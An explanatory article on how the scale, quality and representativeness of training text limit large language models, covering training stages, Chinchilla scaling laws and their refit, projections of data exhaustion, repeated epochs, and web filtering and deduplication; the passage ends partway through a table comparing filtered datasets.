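# Training data for large language models: how its scale, quality and representativeness limit what a model learns

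## What is a language model trained on, and how can the data limit it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Each model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text, called the corpus. Whatever a model learns about French grammar or tax law comes almost entirely from the corpus, so the corpus's size, errors and omissions all affect what the model can do and for whom it works well.

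### Predicting the next token

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or part of a word; English runs at roughly four tokens to every three words. Take the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima." After the first five words, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may hold more than 100,000 entries. Suppose it gives "Lima" a probability of 0.9. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that number, about 0.11. At a probability of 0.01 the penalty would be about 4.6. The average penalty over a text of N tokens is the loss:

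L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token t | all the tokens before t)

During training, an algorithm processes the corpus in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, a penalty for poor predictions. Developers also measure the loss on text kept out of training, where lower is better.

At this stage the penalty depends only on the text. If the corpus neither states nor implies a fact, a model that encodes the fact scores no better than one that doesn't, so training doesn't push the parameters towards it. A corpus can imply much that it never states. For example, millions of worked sums imply the rules of addition, and a model that has learned those rules can add two numbers that never appeared together. But text about other people doesn't imply a particular stranger's date of birth, however much of it there is.

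The expected loss is lowest when the probability a model assigns to each continuation equals the share of cases in which that continuation follows in the training text. If "The nurse said that" continues with "she" nine times in ten in that text, the best-scoring probability for "she" is 0.9, even if the share of women among actual nurses is different. A model that predicts its training text well has therefore learned the text's proportions along with its facts.

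When the training data lacks some information, a user can paste a document containing it into the prompt, or software can run a web search for the model. This supplies the information for one conversation and doesn't change the model's parameters.

### The stages of training and the data for each

Developers train language models in stages, and the later stages use far less data than the first. Few developers publish the details of every stage, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has done so. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the institute has released the data as well. The amounts below are for the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons step by step before it answers.

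| Stage | Kind of data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code, encyclopaedias | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | The best pretraining text, plus maths and code problems and questions with answers | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining text | 100 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Prompts with full answers | 2.25 million examples |
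| Preference tuning | Prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | 200,000 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a way of scoring the answer | About 100,000 prompts |

Pretraining is the next-token prediction described above, on the broadest text available. Continued pretraining trains a finished base model further in the same way, usually on text from one field or language. The midtraining and long-context stages are similar, except that the developer runs them before releasing the base model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip company Nvidia, describes an experiment of this type. Nvidia's engineers took a smaller model already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, including legal text, which increased the total by less than 1%.

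In fine-tuning, the model learns from chosen examples, each a prompt with an answer to imitate. People can write or label these answers, which takes time and money. Ettinger and colleagues instead collected prompts from public datasets, generated most of the answers with other developers' models, and removed answers that failed automatic checks.

Reinforcement learning needs a prompt and a way to score the response. The model attempts a task several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score well. Maths answers can be checked against a known answer, and programs can be run against tests. For work with no mechanical check, the Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it writes rubrics (lists of criteria) and has the model itself grade attempts against them. This stage depends less on written text, because the model produces the attempts and the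 new information comes from the score. But what the model learned earlier still limits which tasks it can learn from. Ettinger and colleagues drop any group of attempts that all earn the same score, including groups in which every attempt fails, because the algorithm can't learn from them.

The difference in amounts is just as large when someone adapts a finished model. Nvidia pretrained one model on 25 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting that model to Welsh and British use with about 116,000 examples, or 712 million tokens. That is about one token for every 35,000 in the original corpus. Most of the 712 million tokens are records of command-line work, and about 46 million come from Welsh legislation, proceedings of the Welsh parliament and Welsh chat combined.

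### Where the text comes from

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and much of that from Common Crawl, a non-profit that provides free copies of public web pages. In the Olmo 3 mix, Common Crawl pages make up 76% of tokens, academic PDFs 14%, computer code 7%, and mathematical web pages just under 3%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together account for 0.04%. Nvidia's mix for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* has a smaller share of crawled pages, some rewritten by a model. They make up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, where the engineers favoured quality over variety.

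Developers have trained language models on books from the start, and the practice has been contested. The makers of BookCorpus, an early collection, downloaded around 7,000 self-published books without asking the authors. In 2025 Anthropic settled a copyright case over books for $1.5 billion. Developers also license text from publishers, reuse conversations with their own users, pay people to write, and generate text with models.

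Most raw web pages are unusable, so developers discard nearly all of them when building a corpus. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages that a language classifier did not recognise as English, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication, which removes exact copies, near copies and repeated passages, cut the number to 9.7 billion, because the same pages appear in many crawls. Classifiers then sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality, and the team drew its final training mix from about 3.15 billion of them, a little over 1% of the original number.

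Training corpora have grown enormously. BookCorpus, the main corpus for OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, held 985 million words. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020. The largest commonly cited figure is 240 trillion tokens, for DCLM-Pool, a collection of 200 billion documents that *DataComp-LM* (2024) built from all Common Crawl data before 2023. That is roughly 180,000 times the size of BookCorpus, but DCLM-Pool is unfiltered, and nobody would train on it as it stands. Among open models of 2026, Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on 20 trillion tokens, and the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* trained on 32 and 33 trillion.

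These totals count every token a model processed, including repeats, so the number of unique tokens may be smaller. The Olmo 3 team, for example, turned 137 billion tokens of code into 409 billion by using many files several times. A total also doesn't always show how much text a developer had. Nvidia's engineers settled on 20 trillion tokens after training twice became unstable, and a shortage of data played no part in the decision.

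OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how many tokens they used to train their current flagship models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added companies, but they also found companies withholding facts that they had published before. Companies that release their models for download may still disclose little about the data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release models this way and averaged 30 on the index. DeepSeek describes its corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens in two paragraphs, without giving the share of any source or language. Most public knowledge about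 the effects of data therefore comes from a few open projects and from experiments on small models, and applying it to the largest commercial systems involves some guesswork.

### Scale, quality and representativeness

Scale is the number of tokens in the training text. It is easier to measure than quality or representativeness, and researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's loss from scale, model size and computation.

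Quality is how accurate, coherent and informative the text is. Developers can't measure this directly, so they use substitutes. The quality classifier for Olmo 3, for example, is a small program that learned to tell two sets of text apart. The first set contained chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from an online forum, and the second contained ordinary web pages. A high score means a page resembles the first set. This is a reasonable substitute for measuring usefulness, but a good poem or a parish register might score badly. The real test of quality is whether a model improves after training on the text.

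Representativeness is how closely the mix of languages, people, places and subjects in the data matches the mix that will come up when the model is used. Unlike scale, it can be measured only for a specified use.

Scale, quality and representativeness don't always go together. The Olmo 3 web pool holds about 8 trillion tokens and has been through every cleaning step above. It suits a student who asks about chemistry in English, but it is close to useless for a Welsh speaker because the team kept only English pages. The team also kept only English academic PDFs. Fine-tuning adds some other languages, but the multilingual collection makes up only about 4% of the examples. The Welsh legislation and parliamentary proceedings in the Jupiter-N mix are carefully edited and in the right language, but they total fewer than 10 million tokens and represent Welsh only as legislators use it.

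### Three ways in which data limit a model

Some information is missing from the training data. The web text for Olmo 3 stops at the end of 2024 and its copy of Wikipedia at March 2023, so the model cannot have learned about later events from them. Other gaps are deliberate and have good reasons. The crawler that collected the academic PDFs did not go behind paywalls and followed site owners' instructions, and Ettinger and colleagues then deleted 4.9% of the remaining documents because they contained sensitive personal information.

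A second limit is that some information in the corpus is too rare or too noisy for the model to learn. *DeepSeek-V4* reports results for two models, one with 284 billion parameters and one with 1.6 trillion, trained on nearly the same amount of text. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model scores 88.7 and the larger 90.1 on MMLU, a broad test of textbook knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short and often obscure factual questions, they score 30.1 and 55.2. The two runs differed in some details besides size, but many of the facts were probably in the text and the smaller model failed to retain them. Nvidia's engineers got a similar result by changing the data instead of the model's size. They turned statements from Wikipedia articles into quiz questions and added these near the end of a training run, and accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA rose from 40 to 50. Practice with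 the question format may explain part of that gain.

Minimizing the loss trains a model to predict the errors in its data along with the facts. If half the pages that mention a battle give the same wrong year, the prediction with the lowest loss splits its probability between the two dates, and training provides no independent record of which is correct.

In the remaining case, the model learns something skewed. One example is data in which a nurse is "she" nine times in ten. Another is fine-tuning on answers written by other models, which carry those models' habits. Much of the Olmo 3 team's material came from Chinese models, and the team found it necessary to filter out answers that mentioned other model developers, along with reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values".

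The three limits call for different remedies. Adding more text from the same sources increases the number of times a rare fact is mentioned, but it leaves the proportions roughly unchanged and cannot supply what those sources never contained. The limits are hard to tell apart from a model's answers, because a wrong answer looks much the same whichever limit caused it, and without access to the corpus nobody can check whether it contained the right answer.

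## How much does more text help, and what happens when it runs out?

More training text lowers a model's loss, but each doubling lowers it by less than the one before. Researchers measure this by training many small models on different amounts of text and fitting a curve to the final losses. The best-known curve is the Chinchilla law, which takes its name from a model that DeepMind built to test it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted this formula to the results:

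L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants, which the team chose to match the measured losses as closely as possible.

E is the loss that would remain if the model and its training text were both infinitely large. It isn't zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "She ordered a", dozens of words would make sense, and no amount of training would let a model always predict which one the writer picked. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

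### What a doubling of the text buys

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size and that much text, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

With 2.8 trillion tokens, only the last term changes. It falls to 0.1344, which lowers the loss to 1.908. The second 1.4 trillion tokens lower the loss by 0.029, which means the model's typical (geometric average) probability for the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 14.8%. The next doubling lowers the loss by 0.024 and the one after that by 0.020.

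These constants contain an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of dots in a published chart. They refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the main cause of the error was that their fitting program had stopped too early. The table applies both sets of constants to a model with 70 billion parameters.

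| Training tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.908 | 1.957 |
| 5.6 trillion | 1.884 | 1.944 |
| 11.2 trillion | 1.865 | 1.934 |
| Unlimited | 1.773 | 1.899 |

The refit makes extra text look less valuable. The first doubling lowers the loss by 0.017 instead of 0.029, and even unlimited text would lower it by 0.075. But the refitted constants are uncertain too, with a standard error on B of 1,293, more than half of B itself.

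### Twenty tokens per parameter

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOPs, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text. Adding 1% to either takes the same extra compute, and the best split is the one where both additions lower the loss equally. At Chinchilla's size, the refitted formula gives a reduction of about 0.00028 for either, so Chinchilla is almost exactly at the best split. Its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. With the originally published constants, 1% more text would lower the loss by 0.00046 and 1% more parameters by only 0.00028, so the formula puts the best ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter. This was puzzling before the refit, because Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the ratio in two other ways, and both gave about 20.

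*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to computation raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), so it stays the same at every budget only if α equals β. With the published constants, the ratio rises by about 25% for every tenfold increase in computation, but with the refit constants it falls by about 6%.

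Chinchilla was a direct test of the rule. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained with roughly the same computation. Hoffmann and colleagues found it did better on nearly every task they tried.

Developers now train far past 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. Olmo 3, the open model described above, was pretrained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

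The formula can show why this over-training is worthwhile. With the refitted constants, 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give a loss of 2.022, against 1.974 for Chinchilla. (This isn't Llama 3's measured loss, since Meta used different text.) Training the smaller model takes about 22% more computation. But generating a token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, so each token takes 16 billion FLOPs with the smaller model and 140 billion with the larger one. After about a trillion generated tokens, the smaller model has used less computation overall, including training. OpenAI was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, and at that rate it would pass a trillion tokens in nine days. A company with many users will often accept a somewhat worse model that takes much less computation to run. Over-training also makes demand for text grow faster than the 20-to-1 rule implies.

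### How well loss predicts accuracy

Users care more about right answers than about loss, and the two are only loosely related. A small difference in loss can go with a large difference in accuracy. With the published constants, the formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.993, only 0.057 above Chinchilla's, but on MMLU, the test of textbook knowledge, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but in college mathematics it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%.

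Smaller models show the same unevenness. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose losses differed by just 0.03. The version with the lower loss scored 10.2 points higher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 2.2 points higher on SciQ, a set of science questions, but it did no better on two of the eight measures. A lower loss is therefore good evidence that a model has improved somewhat on average, but weak evidence that it has improved on any particular task.

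Loss also gives a fair comparison only between models tested on text that suits them equally. A model trained half on computer code will look bad on a test made of news articles, even if it is good at other things. The fitted curve, too, becomes less reliable for runs larger than those it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the errors grew with the gap in computation. The worked examples here are therefore a better guide to the shape of the diminishing return than to the third decimal place of the loss.

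### How much public text exists

If models need ever more text, the supply could limit them. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable, public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A longer paper of the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which the Epoch AI team has since revised, gives the details.

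The calculation starts with Google's index, which the team estimated at about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These figures give 440 trillion tokens, and allowing for the uncertainty in each gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of that text is poor, and the team judged from filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, once duplicates were removed, without hurting the model. They then multiplied the result by three to five, because a developer can train on the same text several times.

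The figure of 300 trillion useful training tokens includes repeats, so the distinct text amounts to roughly 60 trillion to 100 trillion tokens.

The team estimated demand by averaging two projections. One assumed that training sets would keep growing at their historical rate of about 2.4 times a year. The other started from expected growth in computation and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. On the combined projection, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with 2028 as the median. If developers over-trained models by using five times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, the date would be 2027, and at a hundred times it would have been 2025.

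In 2022 the same team forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the stock because other researchers had shown that well-filtered web pages could match books and scientific papers as training text, and that repeating text did little harm at first.

Nobody outside the largest companies knows whether any model has been trained on the full stock of text. The biggest disclosed runs among the 2026 models described above used 20 trillion to 33 trillion tokens, at most about a tenth of the estimated stock. If training runs had grown 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached around 90 trillion to 130 trillion by 2026. Developers who publish their figures have therefore fallen well behind the projection, though those who keep them secret may have used much more. Some shortages arrive before the full stock is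 used, because a developer who keeps only the best pages has much less text to draw on.

Adding the unused text, to go from 33 trillion to 300 trillion fresh tokens, would lower the loss by 0.013 with the refitted constants and by 0.031 with the published ones. Either figure is close to the reduction from one doubling at Chinchilla's scale. These estimates extend the formula far beyond the range of the experiments, but they suggest that the last nine-tenths of the stock would bring a modest gain. A developer can also keep the text fixed and enlarge the model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could deliver gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computation before levelling off.

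### Private text and blocked crawlers

Some people doubt that data is running out, because most of what people write never appears on the public web. Estimates by Villalobos and colleagues partly support this view. They estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, which could bring the raw total, including the public web, to 3 quadrillion.

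Even so, the team calculates that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because they project that demand will more than double every year. They also doubt that developers could use much of it. Training on private messages would gravely violate their writers' privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. The writing is also likely to be worse than ordinary web text. Competing companies hold separate parts of it, so no single developer could collect it all. Company records and other internal documents raise similar permission problems, although their owners can use them to adapt a model for themselves.

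Site owners are closing off some of the public web. A site can list the crawlers it wants to keep out in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers comply voluntarily. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 sites whose pages appear in common training corpora. By 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted at least 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web corpus. Among the most important and best-maintained sources, the share was at least 28%, and most of the change had come within a single year. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

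The estimate of 300 trillion tokens doesn't account for these restrictions because it relies on Google's search index, and a site can allow search engines while blocking crawlers that collect training data. The restrictions also affect some sources more than others. Losing a quarter of the best-maintained sources matters more than losing 5% of all tokens, since those sources include many of the pages a developer would most want to keep.

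### Training on the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text for several epochs. Developers were already doing this on a small scale in 2022, when Chinchilla's training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure the effect of repeating training data. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion different tokens once, and another of the same size on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. They also found no significant difference in task performance for up to about four passes through the data.

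To describe what happens with more repetition, they worked out how much fresh text would have the same effect as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one), and D′ is the equivalent amount of fresh text. The idea is that a model learns part of what a passage has to teach on each reading, so every repeat is worth slightly less than the last. R\* sets how fast the value falls. The team's fitted value was about 15.4, which means a loss of roughly 6% per repeat. For a corpus of 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives these results:

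| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Contribution of the final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 85 billion |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,059 billion | 39 billion |
| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,518 billion | 8 billion |
| No limit | No limit | 1,640 billion | Approaches zero |

Over four epochs, or passes through the same dataset, repeated text is nearly as good as new text, but the fortieth pass through a dataset of 100 billion tokens helps only as much as training on 8 billion tokens of new text.

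Muennighoff and colleagues also tried replacing missing English text with Python code, and found that code could make up half of the training tokens without lowering scores on English tasks. Doubling a corpus with code and training on it for four passes would therefore provide eight times as many training tokens with little loss in performance, at least on the tasks they tested.

### When repetition does harm

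Extra epochs can make a model worse. The formula above is known to miss this, since it treats them as useless at worst. After enough passes, the model begins to memorise particular sentences, including their quirks and errors. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text rises, a problem called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their experiments, for example in models trained for 44 epochs, and excluded runs they identified as overfitted from their fit.

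Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, went back to the Chinchilla formula and added a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

D now counts every token processed, including repeats, and P is a constant fitted to the experiments. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as unique text increases. A larger model can memorise more of a small corpus, so it overfits sooner.

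The team then used a more detailed version of this formula to choose the model size and number of epochs for a fixed amount of computation and 500 million unique tokens. The original Chinchilla formula, which counts repeated tokens as new, gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and training that model produced a loss of 3.02. Muennighoff's formula gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, with a loss of 2.96. The new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, with a loss of 2.88.

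Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly by comparing each run on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh one, but the value then fell much faster than in the 2023 formula. By that formula, repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as fresh ones at about 25 epochs. Chai and Xiong found that this happened at four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. Their models had at most 361 million parameters in the main experiment, so the exact numbers may not hold for larger models.

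They also tested how the safe number of epochs depends on model size. With a fixed corpus of 1 billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. This explains much of the apparent disagreement among earlier studies, since some held the corpus fixed and others let it grow. Up to four epochs is a reasonable starting point, but a very large model on a small corpus may tolerate fewer.

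The order of the repeats also matters. Training on one part of the corpus several times in a row before moving to the next can raise the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.3 in the units used above, which is a large difference given that the text is the same.

### Getting more from a fixed corpus

Some of the harm from repetition comes from training methods designed for a single pass. One is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter can stay large only if the text keeps pushing it away from zero. Patterns that recur throughout the corpus do this, but an oddity from a single document usually doesn't, so stronger weight decay discourages memorising. In the experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, raising weight decay to ten times its usual setting cut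 the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, larger models and more epochs helped at first but then hurt performance, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with these settings was about 3.75. The team then tuned weight decay separately for each model size and found that the best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards a projected limit of 3.43.

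Ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, worked better. The models are trained on the same text but start from different random parameters and get the text in a different order, so their mistakes differ somewhat and partly cancel out. Averaging three models with 300 million parameters each beat the projected limit for a single model of any size.

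| Method, on 200 million tokens | Loss | Text the usual method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, best size and epochs | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, projected to unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling, both projected to their limit | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The figure of 5.17 comes from projecting to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble the team trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, still saved a factor of 3.75. The gains carried over to tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the best ensemble beat the best model with ordinary weight decay by 9% on average.

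An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by having the ensemble generate text and training a single small model on that text together with the original corpus. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. They also tried ensembling when they continued pretraining a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, while a single model trained with the usual settings on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

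Later work has made these methods more practical. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier formula by Lovelace and colleagues led to the strange result that the best achievable loss rose once computation passed a certain point. They traced this to keeping weight decay and other settings the same at every scale, and to leaving out ensembling. In their fit, the best weight decay rises by about 58% when the number of epochs doubles and falls by about 45% when the amount of unique text doubles. On 100 million tokens, the older method reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOPs. The new one reached 3.27 with the same computation and went below 3.20 with ten times as much.

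Xu and colleagues trained the model on copies of the text with some tokens randomly hidden, as well as on the normal text. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. They also compared standard models, which predict the next word, with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words. Giving both kinds enough weight decay removed most of the advantage that other researchers had reported for diffusion models when text is scarce.

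Smaller changes to training also help. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 1 billion tokens. Using smaller batches, which make parameter updates more frequent and noisier, raised the number of useful epochs from 8 to 20. Rearranging the documents into new sequences in each epoch and changing how the model represents tokens raised it to 32. However, small batches slow training because they leave less work to share among many chips. Min extrapolates that training a 70-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens could take more than 20 years.

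These experiments on overfitting, weight decay and ensembling all used small models, mostly with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and corpora of at most a few billion tokens. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens in their main experiment, one hundred-thousandth of the 20 trillion used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The saving held up when they repeated their tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of a leading commercial model. The methods are closer to practical use where text is already scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one public web collection leaves about 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

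## What makes training text good, and does filtering always pay?

Developers throw away most of the web text they collect, because a model usually learns more from clean text than from the same amount of raw text. Many experiments support this for models with a limited training budget. But filtering also shrinks the supply of text, and recent experiments suggest that a large enough model, trained for long enough, would do better on all the raw text.

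### From web pages to a corpus

A crawl stores web pages as HTML, the code that browsers turn into a display, so the first step is to extract the text and leave behind menus, adverts and scripts. Common Crawl offers its own extracted text, but models trained on it do worse. *DataComp-LM* trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on three extractions of the same crawl and compared them on CORE, an average over 22 tasks in which random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Models trained on Common Crawl's version scored 20.7, while those trained on text from two stricter programs, resiliparse and trafilatura, scored 24.1 and 24.5. *DataComp-LM* chose resiliparse because it runs eight times faster than trafilatura.

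The next rules discard whole pages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much text each rule leaves. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool, the unfiltered collection of 240 trillion tokens, and made five filtered versions of the sample.

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English, alone | Pages that a small language classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
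| Repetition, alone | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words, alone | Pages with at least two uses of words such as "the", "of" and "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The first three filters each ran on the full sample, so their shares can't be multiplied together. The English filter removes the most text, much of it good writing in other languages. The repetition rule targets spam and automatically generated pages, and the stop-word rule targets lists of keywords or product codes, which contain few ordinary sentences. A little under half of the English text passes the full set of RefinedWeb rules.

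Some evidence suggests that rules like these catch unusual text. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a European Portuguese corpus of 41 billion tokens, tested four language models on the documents that two standard sets of quality rules had removed. All four, including one trained only on English, predicted the removed documents less well than the ones that were kept. This is consistent with the rules removing garbled pages, though a page can also be hard to predict because it contains something new.

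### Finding near copies

The same press release or product description can appear on hundreds of sites with small changes. To find such copies, a program turns each document into a set of short word sequences and measures how far two sets overlap, using a quantity called Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = (sequences in both A and B) / (sequences in A or B or both)

"Shop now for red shoes" and "Shop now for blue shoes" each contain four pairs of neighbouring words. They share two of the six distinct pairs, so their similarity is 0.33. Two 500-word pages that differ by a single word have a similarity of about 0.99.

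Comparing billions of pages with one another would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns every word pair into a number that looks random, and the program stores only the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity, because every distinct pair across the two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the pages match only when the pair with that number occurs in both. Repeating this with 256 hash functions and counting the matches estimates the similarity to within about 0.03. The program then groups pages whose stored numbers partly agree, so it compares only likely copies.

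In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) used these settings with similarity thresholds from 0.7 to 1.0. From each group of linked copies, they kept the page that a language model predicted best. The DataComp-LM team compared MinHash with a Bloom filter, a compact record of passages already processed. Models trained on the two deduplicated datasets scored within 0.2 CORE points of each other, and the Bloom filter worked better on collections above 10 terabytes.

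### What a quality classifier selects

The last step is usually a quality classifier. The one for DCLM-Baseline works like Olmo 3's. It uses a small, fast program called fastText and was trained on about 400,000 documents. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, and from highly rated explanations on a Reddit forum. DataComp-LM then kept the top-scoring 10% of pages.

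The choice of good examples for training the quality classifier made a large difference. Models with 7 billion parameters had a CORE score of 35.7 when the classifier that selected their training text was trained to recognise Wikipedia, 37.5 when it was trained on a mix of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, and 41.0 when it was trained on instructions and explanations. With the last classifier, keeping 20% of pages instead of 10% lowered the score to 38.7. Human ratings of quality were of limited use in picking good training text.

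Other ways of selecting pages did worse than fastText. In a comparison using models with 1.4 billion parameters, fastText raised CORE from 27.5, the score without selection, to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised it to 28.6. Keeping the pages with the highest PageRank, a score based on links from other pages, lowered it to 26.1. Ardalani and colleagues also found that training on only high-PageRank pages did no better than training on unselected text.

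FineWeb-Edu, released in the same year, used a different idea of quality. Its makers had a language model grade pages for educational value and trained a classifier on the grades. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), this kept 1.3 trillion tokens of a 15-trillion-token corpus built from 96 crawls. DataComp-LM compares models trained on both datasets with other models of similar size:

| Training text | Training tokens | CORE | MMLU |
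|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, mostly RefinedWeb | 1 trillion | 44.1 | 27.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 7B | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline, 7B | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 |
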